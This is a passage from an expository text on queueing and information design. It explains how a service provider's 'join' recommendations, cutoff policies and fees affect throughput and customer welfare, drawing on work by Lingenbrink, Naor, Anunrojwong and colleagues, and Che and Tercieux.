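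The general proof uses the same logic. The provider should never turn away someone who would join if they could see the line. Admitting these customers makes the system empty less often, and because they gain from joining, it also makes "join" more attractive. Now consider the lengths at which a customer who could see the line would leave. If the provider sometimes tells customers to leave at one of these lengths while admitting people at longer ones, it can shift some of the probability of saying "join" from the longer lengths to the shorter one, as above, without losing throughput. It can repeat this until customers always join below some length and never join above it, with at most one length at which the message is random.

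Throughput rises with the cutoff, so the provider raises the cutoff until the "join" constraint binds. The "do not join" constraint always holds, because the provider sends that message only when joining would make the customer worse off. The argument works whenever the payoff from joining never rises with the length of the line and eventually becomes negative, even if waiting costs are not proportional to time.

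A provider can describe such a policy with two numbers: the queue length below which it always says "join" and the probability of saying so at that length. This makes the policy easy to announce, but customers who can't see the queue still can't check whether the provider is following it. Lingenbrink's argument that the policy's simplicity makes the commitment assumption harmless therefore seems too strong.

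The proof relies on every joiner being worth the same to the provider. Lingenbrink gives an example in which the provider can tell apart two kinds of customer, who pay fees of 50 and 1. The best policy turns low-fee customers away from an empty system, though they would be willing to join, and admits a tenth of them when one person is there. Admitting them to an empty system would take up places that high-fee customers are willing to pay for. Cutoffs are optimal again if both kinds pay the same fee, or if the provider sets the two fees optimally. The problem is harder when the provider can't tell customers apart, since it may then need many more messages. *Optimal congestion signaling under customer heterogeneity with private types* (2024) covers this case for a server that maximises throughput.

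### How much the provider gains, and from whom

When λ = μ, a cutoff of K makes all queue lengths from 0 to K equally likely. A customer who hears "join" is therefore equally likely to take any position from 1 to K and expects to wait (K + 1)/(2μ). Customers accept this as long as K is at most 2μV/C − 1, so the best cutoff is that number, rounded down. Customers who can see the line stop joining when its length reaches μV/C, rounded down. When V is many times C/μ, the cost of waiting through one average service, hiding the line nearly doubles its maximum length.

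If 2μV/C − 1 is not a whole number, the provider uses the leftover slack by randomising. With V = 1.75, the formula gives 2.5. The provider always says "join" when fewer than two people are present and says it with probability 0.4 when there are two, which brings throughput to 0.71.

The formula is more complicated for other arrival rates, but the method is still to raise the cutoff until a customer who hears "join" is indifferent between joining and not joining. The results below keep μ = C = 1 and V = 1.5.

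| Arrivals per hour | Throughput with no information | With full information | With the best recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Lingenbrink's numerical comparisons show the same pattern. At low arrival rates, silence works better than full disclosure, because the average wait is short enough that everyone joins, and nobody sees the occasional long line. At high rates, full disclosure works better, because customers who are told nothing expect a long wait. Recommendations do at least as well as either, and their advantage is largest at intermediate rates. When arrivals are very frequent, the server is almost always busy even if people join only when the system is empty, so recommendations can add little.

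The gain is also small when customers are patient. If V is 10 instead of 1.5, with one arrival per hour, throughput is 0.90 with no information, 0.91 with full information and 0.95 with the best recommendation. The running example, with its jump from 1/2 to 2/3, is a favourable case for persuasion.

The provider's extra throughput in that example leaves customers worse off. Under full information, customers join at a rate of 1/2 per hour and gain 0.5 each, for a total gain of 0.25 per hour. Under the cutoff of 2, customers who find the system empty join at a rate of 1/3 per hour and gain 0.5 each, but customers who find one person ahead join at the same rate and lose 0.5 each compared with staying away, so the total gain is zero.

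Customers are no worse off when the provider uses a cutoff than when it says nothing. In both cases their average payoff is 0 and those who join expect to wait 1.5 hours, but the server completes twice as many services with the cutoff. When the provider says nothing, one joiner in nine joins a line of two or more people, and fear of this keeps others away even when the line is short. A cutoff keeps people out of those long lines, so the average wait stays low enough for many more of them to join.

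All of this assumes that customers who join will stay. Lingenbrink also lets customers leave when a random amount of patience runs out, and the cutoff result still holds. But Lingenbrink concedes in the thesis that a fully rational customer would sometimes leave before then, because the time already spent in line carries information about its length. This is a concern for the running example, where a customer who has just heard "join" is exactly indifferent, so a little bad news would make them leave.

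### One fee instead of many

So far the fee has been fixed. Now suppose the service is worth 5 before the fee. The fee in the running example is then 3.5, because the service there was worth 1.5 after the fee.

A provider could show the line instead of hiding it, and vary the fee with its length. A customer who finds the system empty will pay up to 4, and one who finds one person there will pay up to 3. *Pricing and Queuing* (2016) studies a provider who charges these maximum prices up to some length and then refuses everyone. Refusing customers forgoes some fees but can raise earnings, because it keeps the queue short and customers pay more when it is. In the example, a provider who allows at most one person in the system earns 2 per hour. Allowing two raises this to 2.33, allowing three lowers it to 2.25, and allowing four brings it back to 2. The provider therefore earns the most by charging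 4 at length 0 and 3 at length 1, and admitting nobody at length 2.

A provider with a single fee can earn just as much. It charges 3.5, the average of 4 and 3, hides the line, and says "join" when fewer than two people are there. Customers who hear this expect to wait 1.5 hours and get 5 − 1.5 − 3.5 = 0, so they join. On average, two thirds of a customer join per hour and pay 3.5 each, so the provider again earns 2.33 per hour. Lingenbrink and Iyer prove that the best fixed fee, combined with the best recommendations, always earns as much as the best fees that vary with the length of the line.

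No combination of fees and messages can earn more than the single fee with recommendations. Customers can always stay away, so the provider's revenue cannot exceed the total surplus, which is the value of completed services minus the cost of waiting. The best varying fees maximize this surplus and leave customers none of it, and the single fee with recommendations does the same. With a single fee and no recommendations, the provider can earn at most 2 per hour if it reveals the line and 1.53 if it tells customers nothing.

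According to Lingenbrink, Hassin and Koshman independently found the same equivalence for waiting costs proportional to time (*Profit maximization in the M/M/1 queue*, 2017). Their earlier paper, *Optimal control of a queue with high-low delay announcements* (2014), considers a firm that tells customers only whether congestion is low or high and charges a different fee at each level. They show that this policy can earn arbitrarily many times as much as a single fee with no announcement.

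The ratio can get this large when the service is worth little. If it is worth only 1.1 in the example, customers who know nothing about the line will join only if they think it very unlikely that anyone is ahead, and the provider earns at most about 0.0024 per hour. If it announces when the server is idle and charges 0.1, it earns 0.05 per hour, about 21 times as much. Hassin and Koshman also observe that the most profitable cutoff is usually quite small, and ask whether the provider would lose much by admitting customers only when the server is idle. When the service is worth 5, it would lose a seventh of its revenue.

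Recommendations and varying fees are the two ends of a range. The provider can divide the lengths at which it wants people to join into any groups, reveal which group the current length is in, and charge the average amount that customers would pay at the lengths in that group. Revenue is the same for every division. If the groups have different fees, customers can infer the group from the fee, so the provider doesn't need a separate message.

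The equivalence is most useful to a provider that cannot change its price from hour to hour, but it holds only if the fixed price is the right one. Suppose the fee in the example is fixed at 2. Customers who can see the line then join until there are three people in the system. The provider earns 1.5 per hour and customers gain 0.75, for a total of 2.25. With the best recommendations, the cutoff rises to 5. The provider's revenue rises to 1.67, but the customers' gain falls to 0, so the total falls to 1.67. The total falls because persuasion adds people to a line that was already longer than the surplus-maximising length of 2.

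## Can information alone shorten a queue that is too long?

The provider in the last section wanted as many customers as possible, so it used messages to make the line longer. But at a hospital or a housing office, too many people often join, and a sender who cares about their welfare would like some of them to stay away.

### What a joiner costs everyone else

In *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, Naor (1969) showed that customers who can see the line usually let it grow longer than is good for them as a group. Suppose the service is worth 5, waiting costs 1 per hour, one customer arrives per hour on average, and the server finishes one per hour on average while busy (V = 5 and C = λ = μ = 1). A customer joins if they expect to wait five hours or less, so the line can reach a length of 5. Each length from 0 to 5 is equally likely. The server is busy 5/6 of the time, so it provides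 services worth 25/6 per hour. The line averages 2.5 people, so waiting costs 2.5 per hour. Customers' welfare is the difference, 5/3 per hour.

Suppose the provider admits nobody when two people are already there. The lengths 0, 1 and 2 are then equally likely. Services are worth 10/3 per hour and waiting costs 1 per hour, so welfare rises to 7/3. The server completes a fifth fewer services, but the cost of waiting falls by 60%. No other cap gives higher welfare, since 2 was also the surplus-maximising length in the last section's pricing example, which used the same numbers.

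To see where the loss comes from, take the queue with a cap of 2 and let in one extra customer, just once, as the third in line. This customer expects to wait three hours and gains 2. But the server now has one more service to complete before the line returns to its earlier length, so everything that follows happens an hour later on average. An hour of this queue is worth 7/3 to its customers, so the others lose 7/3 between them. Their loss is larger than the extra customer's gain, but the extra customer has no reason to take it into account. Economists call such an effect on others an externality. Che contrasts this with a competitive market, where someone who pays the price has no direct effect on anyone else.

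Self-interested customers stop joining at a queue length that does not depend on the arrival rate. Naor observes that this alone casts doubt on their choice, because the best cap does depend on that rate. With V = 5, the best cap is 3 if customers arrive half as often as in the example, and 1 if they arrive four times as often.

### Why "do not join" fails when customers are identical

Suppose the provider hides the line and tries to impose the cap of 2 with messages alone. It says "join" when fewer than two people are in line and "do not join" when there are two. As in the last section, a customer told "do not join" would know that exactly two people are ahead and that the expected wait is three hours. But the service is now worth five, so the customer would join anyway.

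A vaguer message does not solve the problem. The provider in the last section filled the second place in line by pooling length 1 with length 0, which occurs often. To keep people away at length 2, a provider would have to pool it with lengths of 5 or more, at which joining is a mistake. But the line can reach 5 only if people join at lengths 2, 3 and 4. If the message kept them away at length 2, the line would never grow long enough to make the message credible.

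Anunrojwong, Iyer and Manshadi (2020) prove in *Information Design for Congested Social Services* that messages can achieve little here. If informed customers stop joining at length n, the best policy that identical customers will obey has a cutoff between n − 1 and n. Their welfare under this policy is at most 1 + 1/n times its full-information level.

In the example, n is 5, and the provider can lower the cutoff to 4. A customer who hears "do not join" then expects a wait of exactly five hours, is indifferent, and leaves. Welfare rises from 5/3 to 2, a factor of 6/5, which is the largest increase the bound allows.

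Even this result depends on customers being indifferent about joining when they find four people ahead. If the service is worth 5.5, they would gain 0.5 by joining. The provider can then turn away only half of those who arrive at that length, because the line must reach five often enough for customers to believe "do not join." Welfare rises from 2.08 to 2.23, whereas an enforced cap of 2 would raise it to 2.67.

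Silence is worse than either, since it again leaves customers with a welfare of 0.

Naor proposes two remedies, an administrative limit on the length of the line or a toll. In the example, any toll above 2 and up to 3 stops customers from joining once two people are there, and the revenue can go back to the public. With a limit, the provider refuses people who would gladly wait, and Naor warns that it would have to explain this carefully because it seems to contradict common sense. The provider need not refuse the newcomer in particular. As *A Characterization of Universally Optimal Queueing Regimes* (2024) points out, total welfare is the same if it removes somebody who is already waiting. (Serving the latest arrival first can also cure the externality, since the customer at the back then delays nobody.)

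If customers are identical, a provider who wants a much shorter queue needs some power besides information. Che and Tercieux let their planner refuse entry. Many public services can neither charge customers nor turn them away, so information can make their queues much shorter only if customers differ.

### When some people have to join

Hospitals in Hamilton publish emergency room waiting times online. The chief of emergency medicine at one of them said that some patients, such as those under a heart or lung specialist, should come however long the wait is, while people with less serious conditions can decide where and when to go. Anunrojwong and colleagues build their model on this difference. High-need users have no alternative and always join the queue. Low-need users have an acceptable alternative, worth 0, and join only if they expect to gain. The provider cannot charge users, turn them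 away or tell the two types apart. But it can show everyone the same message, since only low-need users will act on it.

High-need users make "do not join" credible because they keep joining after low-need users have stopped. Suppose they arrive at rate λ_H, and the provider tells low-need users to join only when the length is below m. Once the length reaches m, only high-need users add to it. A low-need user who hears "do not join" knows that at least m people are there and that there may be many more. With μ = 1, the expected wait works out as

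m + 1/(1 − λ_H).

The second term is the average wait in a queue that only high-need users join. With V = 5 and C = 1, low-need users obey if the total is at least 5. If there are no high-need users, m must be at least 4, as before. If high-need users arrive at a rate of 1/2, m must be at least 3. At a rate of 2/3, low-need users will accept a cap of 2, which identical customers would ignore.

The table shows what this achieves when high-need users arrive at rate 2/3 and low-need users at rate 1/3, and both groups have the same value of service and the same cost of waiting.

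| Policy | Low-need users join | Low-need users' total gain per hour | Average wait of high-need users, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 40% of the time, at any length | 0 | 5.0 |
| Full information | below 5 | 0.42 | 4.9 |
| Recommendation | below 3 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Recommendation | below 2 | 0.47 | 3.6 |
| Refusal based on need | below 1 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| Refusal based on need | never | 0 | 3.0 |

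Both groups do better under either recommendation policy than under full information. High-need users benefit because fewer people are ahead of them. Low-need users lose some places that were worth little to them, but when they join, the line is more often short.

### How close messages come to an enforced policy

The last two rows of the table require a provider who can identify and refuse low-need users. Anunrojwong and colleagues use such a provider as a benchmark and ask how much worse a provider does when it can only send messages. They look for Pareto-efficient policies, which cannot be changed to benefit one group without hurting the other. The calculation uses the linear program from the last section, with a steady flow of high-need arrivals added.

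Every Pareto-efficient policy sets a cutoff line length for low-need users, with or without the power to refuse them, and the cutoff is never above the length at which they would stop joining if they could see the line. Beyond that length, a low-need user who joins is worse off and delays others. The proof that a cutoff is best resembles the one in the last section, except that shortening the line now benefits both groups.

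In the last section, the provider was always close to the point where customers would refuse to join. Here the difficulty is getting people to leave. Suppose low-need users who hear "do not join" strictly prefer to leave, and no other set of messages would be better for both groups. Then no enforced policy would be better for both groups either. If one were, the provider could adjust its messages to move a small step towards it. Both groups would gain, because their welfare is linear in the steady-state probabilities, and low-need users would still obey, because they strictly preferred to leave before the change. This contradicts the assumption that no other messages would be better for both groups.

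Messages therefore work as well as enforcement whenever low-need users accept the cutoff that the provider would like to enforce. In the example, they accept any cutoff of 2 or more. A provider that gives low-need users' welfare at least 64% of the weight wants a cutoff of 2 or 3, so it loses nothing by having only messages. A provider that weights the groups equally would prefer a cutoff of 1, which gives a total welfare of 1.5 per hour. With messages, the best it can achieve is a cutoff of 2, which gives 1.4, compared with only 0.5 under full information.

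Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Once high-need users arrive often enough, low-need users accept any efficient cutoff, and messages do as well as enforcement whatever weights the provider uses. At lower arrival rates, messages match enforcement if the weight on low-need users is high enough. Below that weight, the best cutoff is the lowest one that low-need users accept. When messages match enforcement, both groups benefit from better coordination and typically everyone strictly prefers to obey, whereas the seller in the shop example gained by leaving customers exactly indifferent.

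The comparison with the two simplest policies depends on the arrival rates:

- Some set of messages is better for both groups than full information if lowering the full-information cutoff by one place would not hurt low-need users as a group. This happens when low-need users arrive often enough to get in one another's way. If they are rare, the last one to join gains more than the other low-need users lose, and full information is already efficient.
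- Some set of messages is better for both groups than silence if at least some low-need users would join when told nothing. In the example, this is the case as long as high-need users arrive at a rate below 0.8.

The paper's numerical examples set the value of service at 1 and the cost of waiting at 0.15 per average service time, with total arrivals equal to the server's capacity. With these values, silence is efficient if high-need users make up at least 85% of arrivals. When they make up 87%, messages can match every efficient enforced policy, and some set of messages makes both groups better off than full information does. At 80% and 70%, silence leaves both groups with a welfare of 0, but the efficient message policies still overlap considerably with the enforced ones, especially at 80%. By the formula above, the lowest cutoff that low-need users accept is between 1 and 2 at 80% and between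 3 and 4 at 70%, compared with 6 under full information.

### When nearly everyone is the same

According to the abstract of the published version (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Manshadi, 2023), information design does not improve on full or no information if either group is an overwhelming majority. Which of these two simple policies works, and why, depends on which group is the majority.

If nearly all users have a low need, they are almost identical, and few keep joining once the line is long. When high-need users arrive at a tenth of the server's capacity, the lowest cutoff that low-need users accept in the V = 5 example is between 3 and 4, hardly below the 4 that identical users accept. Full information is then nearly as good as any message, although an enforced cap could still do much better.

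If nearly everyone has a high need, low-need users stay away even when they are told nothing about the line. Suppose high-need users are 90% of arrivals in the same example. They alone create an average wait of ten hours, twice what a low-need user will accept. Publishing the length of the line would draw in some low-need users whenever it was short, and the average wait of high-need users would rise to 11 hours. Silence is the best policy for high-need users, but only more capacity would reduce their ten-hour wait.

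Between these extremes, the results support a hospital display that shows only whether the wait is above or below a threshold, instead of the precise estimate on the usual waiting-time dashboard. Anunrojwong and colleagues add that the hospital would then not have to predict waits accurately in real time, which is difficult.

One weakness of the model is that each user gets a single message on arrival, but someone at home can keep checking the display. If it changes from "long" to "short", they learn that the line is close to the threshold, which the provider did not mean to disclose. The paper argues that the damage would be small, because repeated checks give the same answer when the line is well above the threshold. It does not model users who check repeatedly, and it also assumes that anyone who joins stays until served.

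## Will customers who joined on a recommendation stay in the queue?

In the models so far, almost everyone who joined a queue stayed until the end of service. But a caller on hold can hang up, and a family can take its name off a housing list. This especially threatens the best policies, because they leave a customer who is told to join exactly indifferent between joining and not joining. If the expected remaining wait rises above what it was when that customer joined, they will leave, and the provider will lose some of its planned throughput.

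Che and Tercieux prove that, in a wide class of queues, customers who join on a recommendation never leave before being served, as long as the provider serves people in order of arrival and tells them nothing more after recommending that they join. Customers' freedom to leave then does not make the provider worse off.

### What obedience requires during the wait

Take a customer who has been in the queue for a time t. They have already lost Ct, but they have lost it whether they stay or go, so only the future matters. Write w(t) for the residual wait of a customer who has heard nothing since "join". Staying to the end is worth V − Cw(t) and leaving is worth 0, so dynamic obedience requires

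w(t) ≤ V/C for every t ≥ 0.

At t = 0 this is the obedience constraint for "join" from the earlier sections.

The general version also covers providers who send more messages or remove people from the line. Let b(k, ℓ) be the customer's current belief that the length is k and their own position is ℓ. From there, let σ(k, ℓ) be the probability of eventually getting the service and τ(k, ℓ) the expected remaining time in the queue. The sum over all k and ℓ of

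b(k, ℓ) × [Vσ(k, ℓ) − Cτ(k, ℓ)]

must be at least 0 at every t, for every belief that the provider's messages could have produced by then.

These conditions also rule out plans such as "join, and give up if nothing has happened after an hour". That plan differs from staying to the end only after the hour, and the condition at t = 1 ensures that the customer gains nothing by leaving then.

### What an hour of waiting reveals

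In the running example, λ = μ = C = 1, V = 1.5, and the provider says "join" when fewer than two people are in the system. The provider serves customers in the order they arrive. We assume customers can't tell whether the server has started on their request, as when a technician works out of sight.

A customer who hears "join" is equally likely to be first or second. If they are still there after t hours, there are three possibilities:

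- They started first, and their own service is still running. This has probability ½e^(−t).
- They started second, and the person ahead is still there. This also has probability ½e^(−t).
- They started second and have since moved up. This has probability ½te^(−t), because te^(−t) is the probability of exactly one completion in t hours.

Dividing each by their sum, ½(2 + t)e^(−t), gives the customer's beliefs. The probability of still being second is 1/(2 + t), and so is the probability of having started first. The probability of having moved up is t/(2 + t). Someone in second place expects to wait two more hours and someone in first place one, so

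w(t) = 2 × 1/(2 + t) + 1 × (1 + t)/(2 + t) = (3 + t)/(2 + t).

The residual wait starts at 1.5 hours and falls towards 1.

| Hours in the queue | Share of joiners still there | Probability of being second | Probability of having started first | Residual wait, in hours | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 55% | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 27% | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
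| 4 | 5% | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1.17 | 0.33 |

The customer is indifferent only at the moment of joining. From then on, they strictly prefer to stay.

Waiting has two opposite effects on a customer's belief about being first in line, and Che and Tercieux plot them separately for this queue. After an hour, the probability that the customer started first has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3, since most people who start first are gone by then. But a customer who started second and is still there after an hour has moved up with probability 1/2. If the customer's belief about their starting position had stayed at 1/2, the probability of now being first would be 3/4. With both effects, it is 2/3, up from 1/2 at the start.

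Everyone still in the queue can become more optimistic about their current position, because under FCFS it can only improve. Posteriors have to average to the prior only for a fixed fact, such as the starting position. For example, about 70% of the customers who finish within the first hour started first, compared with a third of those still waiting, and the average over both groups is 1/2.

A customer can regret joining and still be right to stay. They join expecting to wait 1.5 hours, which is the longest wait the service is worth to them. After an hour, they expect a total wait of 2.33 hours, so they would have been better off not joining. But they can't get that hour back, and the remaining 1.33 hours is still less than the 1.5 the service is worth.

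### The model and the theorem

Che and Tercieux let both the arrival rate λ(k) and the total service rate μ(k) depend on the queue length k. Customers are identical, each with value V and waiting cost C. The provider decides whom to admit and remove, in what order to serve people, and what to tell them on arrival and at every later moment, but it can't make anyone join or stay.

The provider maximises

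(1 − α) × R × (services per hour) + α × (customers' total gain per hour),

where R is its profit per service and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on customers. With α = 0 it maximises throughput, like Lingenbrink and Iyer's provider. With α = 1 it maximises customers' welfare, like Naor's planner.

The theorem needs a regularity condition with two parts:

- μ(k) − μ(k−1) never rises with k.
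- λ(k) − λ(k−1) ≤ μ(k) − μ(k−1) for every k ≥ 2.

The first part means that each extra person in the system adds no more to the total service rate than the one before. The second means that as the line gets longer, arrivals don't speed up by more than service does.

The single-server queue satisfies both parts. The first person raises the service rate from 0 to μ and later ones add nothing, while the arrival rate never changes. A queue with c equal servers also qualifies, since the service rate grows by μ for each of the first c people and then stops growing. So does a repair crew that looks after a fixed number of machines, because each broken machine leaves one fewer that can break. A matching market also qualifies if each newcomer is compatible with each waiting person with a fixed probability. When the line is longer, a newcomer is more likely to find a match at once and less likely to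 have to wait. Regularity can fail if a long line attracts more arrivals, as a later section discusses.

The theorem states that, for every regular process and every α, some optimal policy combines a cutoff for entry, FCFS, and no information beyond recommendations. Other policies may do equally well in a particular queue.

The result also holds when the provider chooses its own fee. In the earlier example, the provider charges 3.5 for a service worth 5, which leaves customers with a net value of 1.5. Their situation is then the same as in the running example, so they will stay. Lingenbrink was right that the time already spent in line carries information, but under these conditions that information is favourable on balance.

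### An upper bound for every policy

The provider's full problem is hard to solve directly because it has an obedience constraint for every moment and every message. Che and Tercieux first solve an easier problem, in which the provider picks the steady-state distribution p(k) subject to two conditions that any real policy must meet.

One is the balance inequality from the earlier linear program, now with rates that depend on the length:

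λ(k)p(k) ≥ μ(k+1)p(k+1).

As before, the left side is larger if the provider turns people away. It is also larger if the provider removes people who have joined.

The other condition is that customers as a group don't lose. The sum over k of

p(k) × [μ(k)V − kC]

must be at least 0. This follows from obedience at t = 0. Customers are willing to join after every message that asks them to, so they must also be willing on average. Their average chance of getting the service is the number of services per hour divided by the number of entries per hour. By Little's law, their average time in the queue is the average length divided by the same number of entries. Multiplying the average payoff by the entry rate gives the condition.

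Neither condition depends on the order of service, the messages, or what customers do after joining. The best value in this relaxed problem is therefore an upper bound for all policies, including those that reorder the queue based on its history or keep sending customers updates while they wait. The only restriction on the order of service is that it must not waste capacity while people are waiting.

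In the running example, the relaxed problem is the linear program from the section on arriving customers, without the "do not join" constraint. The bound of 2/3 on throughput does not depend on that constraint, so it still holds. If a policy reaches 2/3 when customers are free to leave, no other policy can achieve higher throughput.

### Why the bound leads to a cutoff

To solve the relaxed problem, Che and Tercieux put a price ξ on the condition that customers don't lose. Each length k is then worth, per hour,

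f(k) = μ(k) × [(1 − α)R + (α + ξ)V] − (α + ξ)Ck.

The first part of regularity implies that each additional person in the system raises the first term by an amount that never grows with k. Each additional person also raises the waiting cost by a constant amount. The value f(k) therefore rises to a peak and then falls.

Below the peak, longer lengths are worth more, so the provider should admit everyone. Suppose that, beyond the peak, a policy turns some people away at one length but still lets the queue grow longer. The provider could instead admit those people and set a lower cap. This moves probability from the longest lengths to shorter ones, where f is higher. A policy that can't be improved this way is a cutoff, possibly with a random choice at K − 1.

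With a single server, f peaks at a length of 1, yet the best cutoff in the running example is 2. The second customer keeps the server busy when the first one leaves, even though they don't make it any faster. For this reason, Che and Tercieux describe the waiting customers as insurance against idle capacity. Each further customer is less likely to prevent an idle spell but adds just as much waiting.

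This solution never requires the provider to remove anyone who has joined. It only remains to check that nobody wants to leave.

### Why the residual wait never rises

Under FCFS, the first ℓ people in the queue together receive service at rate μ(ℓ). From position ℓ, the next relevant event is a completion among these ℓ people, and it comes after 1/μ(ℓ) hours on average. Either it is the customer's own service that ends, or someone ahead leaves and the customer moves up. Someone ahead leaves at rate μ(ℓ−1). If τ(ℓ) is the expected wait from position ℓ, this gives

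μ(ℓ)τ(ℓ) = 1 + μ(ℓ−1)τ(ℓ−1).

The right side grows by 1 with each position, so μ(ℓ)τ(ℓ) = ℓ and the expected wait is ℓ/μ(ℓ). For example, if two servers each finish one customer per hour, the third person expects to wait 3/2 hours, which is half an hour for a server to become free plus an hour of service. The first part of regularity ensures that a worse position never has a shorter expected wait.

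Now let b(ℓ) be the customer's belief that they are in position ℓ. If they are still in the queue a short time dt later, the new b(ℓ) is proportional to

(1 − μ(ℓ)dt) × b(ℓ) + μ(ℓ)dt × b(ℓ+1).

The first term covers a customer who was already in position ℓ when none of the first ℓ people completed service. The second covers a customer who was in position ℓ + 1 and moved up because one of the ℓ people ahead left. The customer divides these terms by the overall chance of still being in the queue to turn them into probabilities.

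That divisor is the same for every position, so it disappears from the ratio of two beliefs. Che and Tercieux therefore follow the likelihood ratio r(ℓ) = b(ℓ)/b(ℓ−1), which compares each position with the one just ahead of it. As dt shrinks to zero, the update becomes

dr(ℓ)/dt = r(ℓ) × [μ(ℓ−1) − μ(ℓ) − μ(ℓ−1)r(ℓ) + μ(ℓ)r(ℓ+1)].

If no ratio ever rises, belief can only shift towards the front of the line, and the residual wait can't rise either.

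At the moment of joining, the steady state gives r(ℓ) = λ(ℓ−1)/μ(ℓ−1), where the arrival rate now counts only the people whom the provider admits. Putting this into the square bracket leaves

[λ(ℓ) − λ(ℓ−1)] − [μ(ℓ) − μ(ℓ−1)].

The second part of regularity keeps this from being positive, and the cutoff helps because it only lowers the admission rate at longer queue lengths. So no ratio rises at the start. After that, r(ℓ) could begin to rise only if r(ℓ+1) had already begun to rise. The last ratio, r(K), has no ratio after it, so no ratio ever rises.

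With a single server, the equation is simpler, as Che shows in a shorter version of the proof:

dr(ℓ)/dt = μr(ℓ) × [r(ℓ+1) − r(ℓ)].

If the provider never randomises, every ratio starts at λ/μ except r(K+1), which is 0 because nobody is ever in position K + 1. At first only r(K) falls. Once it is below r(K−1), r(K−1) falls too, and so on to the front of the line. The running example has just one ratio, r(2), which starts at 1 and satisfies dr/dt = −r². So r = 1/(1 + t), the same as the ratio of the beliefs calculated above.

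In a single-server queue without a cap, all the ratios in the equation start equal and stay equal, so the customer's belief never changes. The provider who said nothing in the earlier example had such a queue. Its customers expected to wait 1.5 hours when they joined, and those still waiting after five hours expected to wait another 1.5, because the good news and the bad news cancel exactly. With a cap, the good news outweighs the bad, because a customer who knows that the line was never longer than K can't keep revising their starting position upwards.

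The improvement can be slow. If V is 3 instead of 1.5, the best cutoff is 5 and a customer who hears "join" expects to wait three hours. A customer still in the queue after three hours expects to wait another 2.1 hours.

The residual wait is thus at most w(0), which is at most V/C because customers were willing to join. The cutoff policy, with FCFS and no information beyond recommendations, satisfies every obedience constraint and reaches the upper bound, so it is optimal.

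The argument assumes that an arriving customer's prior is the steady state. Someone who knows that the office opened ten minutes ago would expect a shorter line. Asked about this at a seminar on Che and Tercieux's paper, Che replied that customers know nothing about calendar time unless the provider tells them, and gave call centres as an example.

### What a position update does

Many phone systems tell callers their place in line. In the running example, a single honest update is enough to break the policy.

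Suppose a customer has waited an hour and expects to wait another 1.33 hours when the provider tells them their position. With probability 2/3 they hear that they are first and expect to wait one more hour. With probability 1/3 they hear that they are still second and expect to wait two. The average is still 1.33 hours, but the service isn't worth a two-hour wait, so a customer who is still second leaves. If the provider gives the update later, the customer is less likely to still be second, but would still leave on hearing it, because the expected wait from second place is always two hours.

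The merging argument from the static model implies that the provider never needs to say more than "stay", because splitting that message into several can only add constraints.

Suppose the provider keeps the cutoff at 2 but tells each customer their position at random moments, once an hour on average. Customers then leave second place twice as fast, half of the time because they move up and half because they give up. The queue lengths 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and throughput falls from 0.67 to 0.60. Customers' total gain rises from 0 to 0.1 per hour because some of them now escape the longer waits. As updates become more frequent, throughput approaches 0.5 and the gain approaches 0.25, their values under full information.

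Some news is harmless, though. Suppose the provider promises to tell customers when they move up, and says nothing otherwise. A customer who has heard nothing after t hours either started first or is still second. Each case has probability ½e^(−t), so the customer considers them equally likely, however long they have waited. The expected residual wait stays at exactly 1.5 hours and the customer stays, just as the worker with the delayed beep kept working at a belief of exactly 0.5. Under recommendations alone, customers come to strictly prefer staying, so the provider can share good news without making those who hear nothing leave.

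Customers may also notice when service begins, which is a harder problem because the provider can't hide it. Callers on hold know that their service hasn't started. In the running example, a caller who has to hold can work out that they are second, and hangs up at once. Throughput is then 1/2, as under full information, so persuasion gains nothing. Call centres therefore fit the model less well than Che and Tercieux suggest. A waiting list for housing fits better, because the "service" is the arrival of the next home and nothing visible happens before that.

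The damage is much smaller when the service is worth many times the cost of waiting through one average service time. With λ = μ, callers who notice the start of service will accept a cutoff of up to 2μV/C − 2, one less than before. If V is 10, the cutoff falls from 19 to 18 and throughput falls from 0.950 to 0.947.

### When the provider must be able to refuse entry

The theorem allows the provider to turn customers away, but the provider often doesn't need to. In the running example, customers who are told "do not join" prefer to leave.

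Che and Tercieux show that a recommendation is enough whenever

Vμ(K) ≤ CK,

which means that a customer who could see the line would gain nothing by taking the last place, K. Everyone whom the provider turns away would be in place K or further back, so they have no reason to insist. The condition holds whenever customers as a group only break even. Their payoffs from the different places then average to zero, and the last place is the worst of them, so it can't be worth more than zero. A provider who cares mostly about its own profit will push the cutoff up to this point.

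A provider who cares about customers stops recommending that people join at a shorter queue length, and people may then want to join against its advice. In the example from the last section, V = 5 and λ = μ = C = 1. If the provider also earns R = 5 per service, each completed service adds 5 to its objective, whatever the weight α. Raising the cutoff from K to K + 1 adds 1/((K + 1)(K + 2)) services per hour, but it also makes the average line half a person longer, which lowers the objective by α/2 per hour. The provider should therefore raise the cutoff as long as (K + 1)(K + 2) is less than 10/α.

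With α = 1, this gives Naor's cutoff of 2. With α between 1/2 and 5/6, it gives 3, and below 1/2 the best cutoff is 4 or more. The last section showed that customers in this example accept "do not join" only if the cutoff is at least 4. K = 4 works even though it fails the inequality above, because the provider never randomises and anyone it turns away would be fifth. The provider can therefore rely on recommendations when α is below 1/2, but has to refuse customers who are willing to wait when α is above 1/2.

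A provider can refuse entry without physically blocking customers. Che points out that it can commit not to serve anyone who joins against its advice, which makes joining worthless. Che adds that a call centre can often get the same effect from a discouraging message with a repetitive soundtrack.

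## Does the policy survive other orders of service?

So far, a customer who joined on a recommendation has stayed because the provider serves people in order of arrival. Economists have recommended other orders, including service in random order (SIRO) and last come, first served (LCFS). On a housing list, where the service is the next home to become available, SIRO gives everyone an equal chance of getting that home, while LCFS gives it to the newest person on the list. At a counter, LCFS means that a newcomer is served immediately and the customer who was being served goes back to waiting.

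The arguments for both orders come from queues that customers can see.

### When customers can see the line

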